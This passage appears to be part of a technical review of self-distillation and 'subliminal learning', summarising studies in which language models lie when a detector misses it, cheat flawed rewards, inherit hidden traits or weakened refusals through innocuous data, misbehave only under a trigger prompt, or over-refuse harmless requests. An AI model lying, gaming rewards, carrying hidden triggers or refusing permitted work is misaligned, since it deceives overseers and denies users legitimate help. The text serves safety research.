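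In an early version of the experiments, the reward favoured lies over true statements when a lie detector missed them, and the detector caught only 70% of lies. Swapping the prompts made the model lie less than ordinary training did, and raised its score on a measure that gave no credit for lies. With a more accurate detector, ordinary training had less lying to reinforce, and swapping the prompts lowered the score, so the method makes results worse when the reward is already good. In another experiment, a general prompt about overfitting to the grading criteria worked better than one describing the exact cheat, so developers may not have to predict how a model will misbehave.

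The direction of the change depends largely on the difference between the two prompts.

| Prompt when the model responds | Prompt when it trains | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages cheating | Neutral | Rose in models that seldom cheated, even with every cheat removed |
| Encourages cheating | Encourages cheating | Fell after every cheat was removed |
| Discourages cheating | Neutral or permissive | Lower than with ordinary training on the same flawed reward |

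Self-distillation for safety usually resembles the last row, because the source context brings out safer behaviour than the target context. For over-refusal, however, a teacher told to refuse belongs in the first row. Suppose a developer gave the teacher that instruction for every request, even harmless ones, and then deleted every wrong refusal. The remaining answers would be helpful, but the reasoning before them might contain many possible reasons to refuse, and the student could learn to look for such reasons. ThinkSafe avoids this by leaving out the instruction for harmless requests. Nobody has tested what happens when a developer leaves it in.

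### Traits carried by random numbers

In the cheating experiment, a careful reader could have found clues in the reasoning. But Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through text with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The teacher model has a trait, such as a love of owls, from its prompt or fine-tuning. It continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student, which starts as the same model without the trait, then trains on the lists. A control student trains on lists from an ordinary copy of the model. The original experiments also used code and step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and misalignment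 instead of a favourite animal.

In the replication, each student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. The effect was sometimes very large. After training on lists from a teacher that had a strong preference for Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its responses, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Yet a simple classifier could barely tell lists written by a teacher with a trait from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

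The students also changed in ways unrelated to the trait. The control student declined to name a favourite politician 20% to 25% of the time, and students of teachers with a favourite declined less often. Training on data that contains no requests to refuse can therefore change how often a model refuses.

The effect varied widely. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and when the teacher wrote chess moves, and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Qwen students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, lists of one-digit numbers carried the trait better than lists of three-digit numbers, although they seem to leave less room for a hidden signal.

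### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, one small enough training step on the teacher's text, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let the teacher then move to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of its change and ε is small. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηεJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

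Δ · (ηε JᵀJΔ) = ηε ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. It leads towards the teacher unless JΔ is zero, meaning the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking a small step to reduce some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its liking for owls equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Someone raises the teacher's a to 1, which also raises a + b to 1. A student trained only on the numbers has to raise a + b to 1 as well, and gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5, giving the student half the teacher's liking for owls. In a differently built model, the numbers might depend on b − a. Raising that to 1 would lower a to −0.5, so the same data would make the model like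 owls less, which is why the shared starting point matters.

The theorem covers a single training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same effect over a whole run once the teacher has moved far from its starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied longer runs in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The student started from the same untrained weights as its teacher and learned, on images of random noise, to match three of the teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% by guessing. The training steps overlapped only very slightly with the direction that improves digit reading (average cosine 0.0075), but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed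 the overlap from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the three outputs as well as before. Removing the overlap required labelled digits, so a developer using this method would have to know what the hidden trait was.

### Whether self-distillation meets the condition

Self-distillation satisfies the theorem's main condition exactly, because the teacher and student start with the same weights. But when only their prompts differ, the change in the teacher's weights, Δ, is zero, and any flaw stored in those weights is already in the student. The theorem applies more directly if a developer first trains the teacher further, perhaps to make it refuse more firmly, and then uses its text to train a fresh copy of the original model.

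A prompt can have a similar effect to a change in weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations, written h, when the model reads unrelated requests x:

v = average over x of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

Adding this vector to the activations of a model without the prompt made its number lists carry the trait. Removing the vector from a model with the prompt removed almost all of the effect. Students trained on the lists developed a similar shift, and undoing it removed more than half of the behaviour they had learned.

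This gives developers a way to predict which traits will spread. Across 16 animals and three models, Blank and colleagues found that the more strongly the vector changed a model's stated preference for an animal, the more strongly a student tended to acquire that preference. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preference, and no student acquired a preference for those animals. A developer could run the same check on an instruction to refuse by adding its vector to the original model and counting refusals of harmless requests. *SafeSteer* showed that a vector can make a model refuse almost everything, so the effect of an instruction to refuse may well be able to spread this way.

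The training method matters too. Blank and colleagues saw the effect only when they used LoRA, a common technique that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Training all the weights did not pass on the preference in any of the three models.

### Conflicting results

Other researchers also describe the effect as real but unreliable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits and found that some passed to the student much better than others. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but recent work has found transfer between different models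 when the training requests cover a broad range of topics.

Results on paraphrasing seem to conflict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the training text, or shuffling the numbers, destroys the signal. But in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned a preference from faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was about something else and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference. The results may be compatible if the paraphrases in the second paper were written by the teacher with the preference, since its choice of words could then carry the signal. If an unrelated model rewrote the text, that might remove the signal.

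Africa and Mani had meant to include subliminal learning among their planted flaws but dropped it as too unreliable. Fewer than 20% of 25 runs raised the preference by more than 5 points. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because their setup was different. Their appendix describes only 50 training examples, far fewer than the 10,000 in the replication. The examples paired number sequences with questions about a favourite animal and always gave "owl" as the answer, so the preference was explicit in the data.

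Hidden preferences can also reach a student that trains only on its own text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a hidden preference scored each of the student's responses once, and the scores served as rewards. The student acquired the preference in 17 of 48 conditions, though two of the 48 were excluded before scoring. The researchers detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but came from a different model or different data. This matters for self-distillation methods in which a copy of the model scores the responses, because the judge then shares the student's starting weights.

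Defences work best when developers know which trait to look for. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far training could move the student along a known trait direction, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. Egan and colleagues tried to find the direction without knowing the trait. They trained the same model separately on several of the teacher's datasets and compared the resulting weight changes. Skills differ between datasets, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should shift the weights in the same direction each time. The method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with little effect on the tasks. However, it always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait. In safety training, that direction could be the refusals the developer wanted, so someone would have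 to inspect it before removing anything.

### Students of teachers with weakened refusals

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (June 2026) ran a test more directly related to safety in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened refusals in two models by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless requests, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same requests. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

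| Strength of the change | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Konig and colleagues summarise the result as a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

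At the greatest strength, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama-2. The students never became as unsafe as their teachers, but Qwen2.5's student fulfilled 60 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 6 for its control. The 95% confidence intervals are about 50% to 69% for that student and 3% to 13% for the control.

Although the requests were harmless, the responses may still have contained a visible signal. Konig and colleagues discarded repetitive and broken responses but didn't check for other differences. A model with weakened refusals might give fewer warnings in ordinary answers, and the student could have learned from that. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs in the safety test were degenerate, which makes that row less reliable. The study also had no teacher altered in a random direction, so some of the harm could come from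 training on the output of a disturbed model.

The reverse experiment would be more informative about over-refusal. Researchers could strengthen the refusal direction in the teacher, keep only its helpful answers to harmless requests, and count how many new harmless requests the student refuses. If that number rose, removing wrong refusals from the training data would not be enough to stop a teacher from passing on its tendency to over-refuse.

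### Removing behaviour that appears only under a particular prompt

Consistency training can also remove a flaw that ordinary tests miss. It did so for the models in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that misbehaved only when their inoculation instruction was restored. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah report the rates for three models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. With the instruction restored, 28.9% to 40.4% of responses were misaligned before consistency training, and almost none were afterwards. The training took only one pass through about 200 of the model's own good responses. Training on 200 ordinary instructions and answers only partly reduced misalignment, so further training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

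The teacher here had a hidden flaw in its weights, but its clean responses still helped remove the flaw from the student. The student started with the same flaw, so the responses couldn't pass on a worse one, and the training pairs included the instruction that triggered the bad behaviour. If the developers had not known about that instruction, they could not have paired it with good responses.

Gautam and Shah did not need to know every version of the prompt. They tried 17 others, including paraphrases and indirect prompts that never mentioned the harmful trait. For extreme sports, misalignment was at most 3% under the paraphrased and indirect prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports similar generalisation for models that adopt a persona after reading a list of individually innocent facts about a person. Training on pairs that used only facts about Hitler also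 stopped the model from adopting 43 other personas. Copying responses eliminated the effect of 50 attacks that put words of agreement at the start of the model's answer.

One reader of the extreme-sports results worried that the model might learn to ignore system instructions regardless of their content. The researchers thought it might well ignore instructions to give harmful advice, and suggested testing which useful abilities the training damages. This is the same risk as the context blindness Tang and Khanna found after training against false beliefs.

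### How much testing can show

The misalignment rates in that experiment come from eight questions with five responses each, or 40 responses per model and prompt. If none of the 40 is misaligned, the true rate could still be several per cent. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

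(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%. At that limit, a model that answers a million similar requests a day could still fail about 1,000 times. The calculation assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it misses half, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.

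Repeating the same prompts provides less evidence than running the same number of trials on different prompts. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 prompts with 100 responses each, and the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the test amounts to only 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate for new prompts of the same kind is then 9.5%.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a flaw appears whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in 100,000 contains it. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing the phrase. The model would still fail on less than 0.1% of ordinary prompts, but anyone who knew the phrase could make it fail every time.
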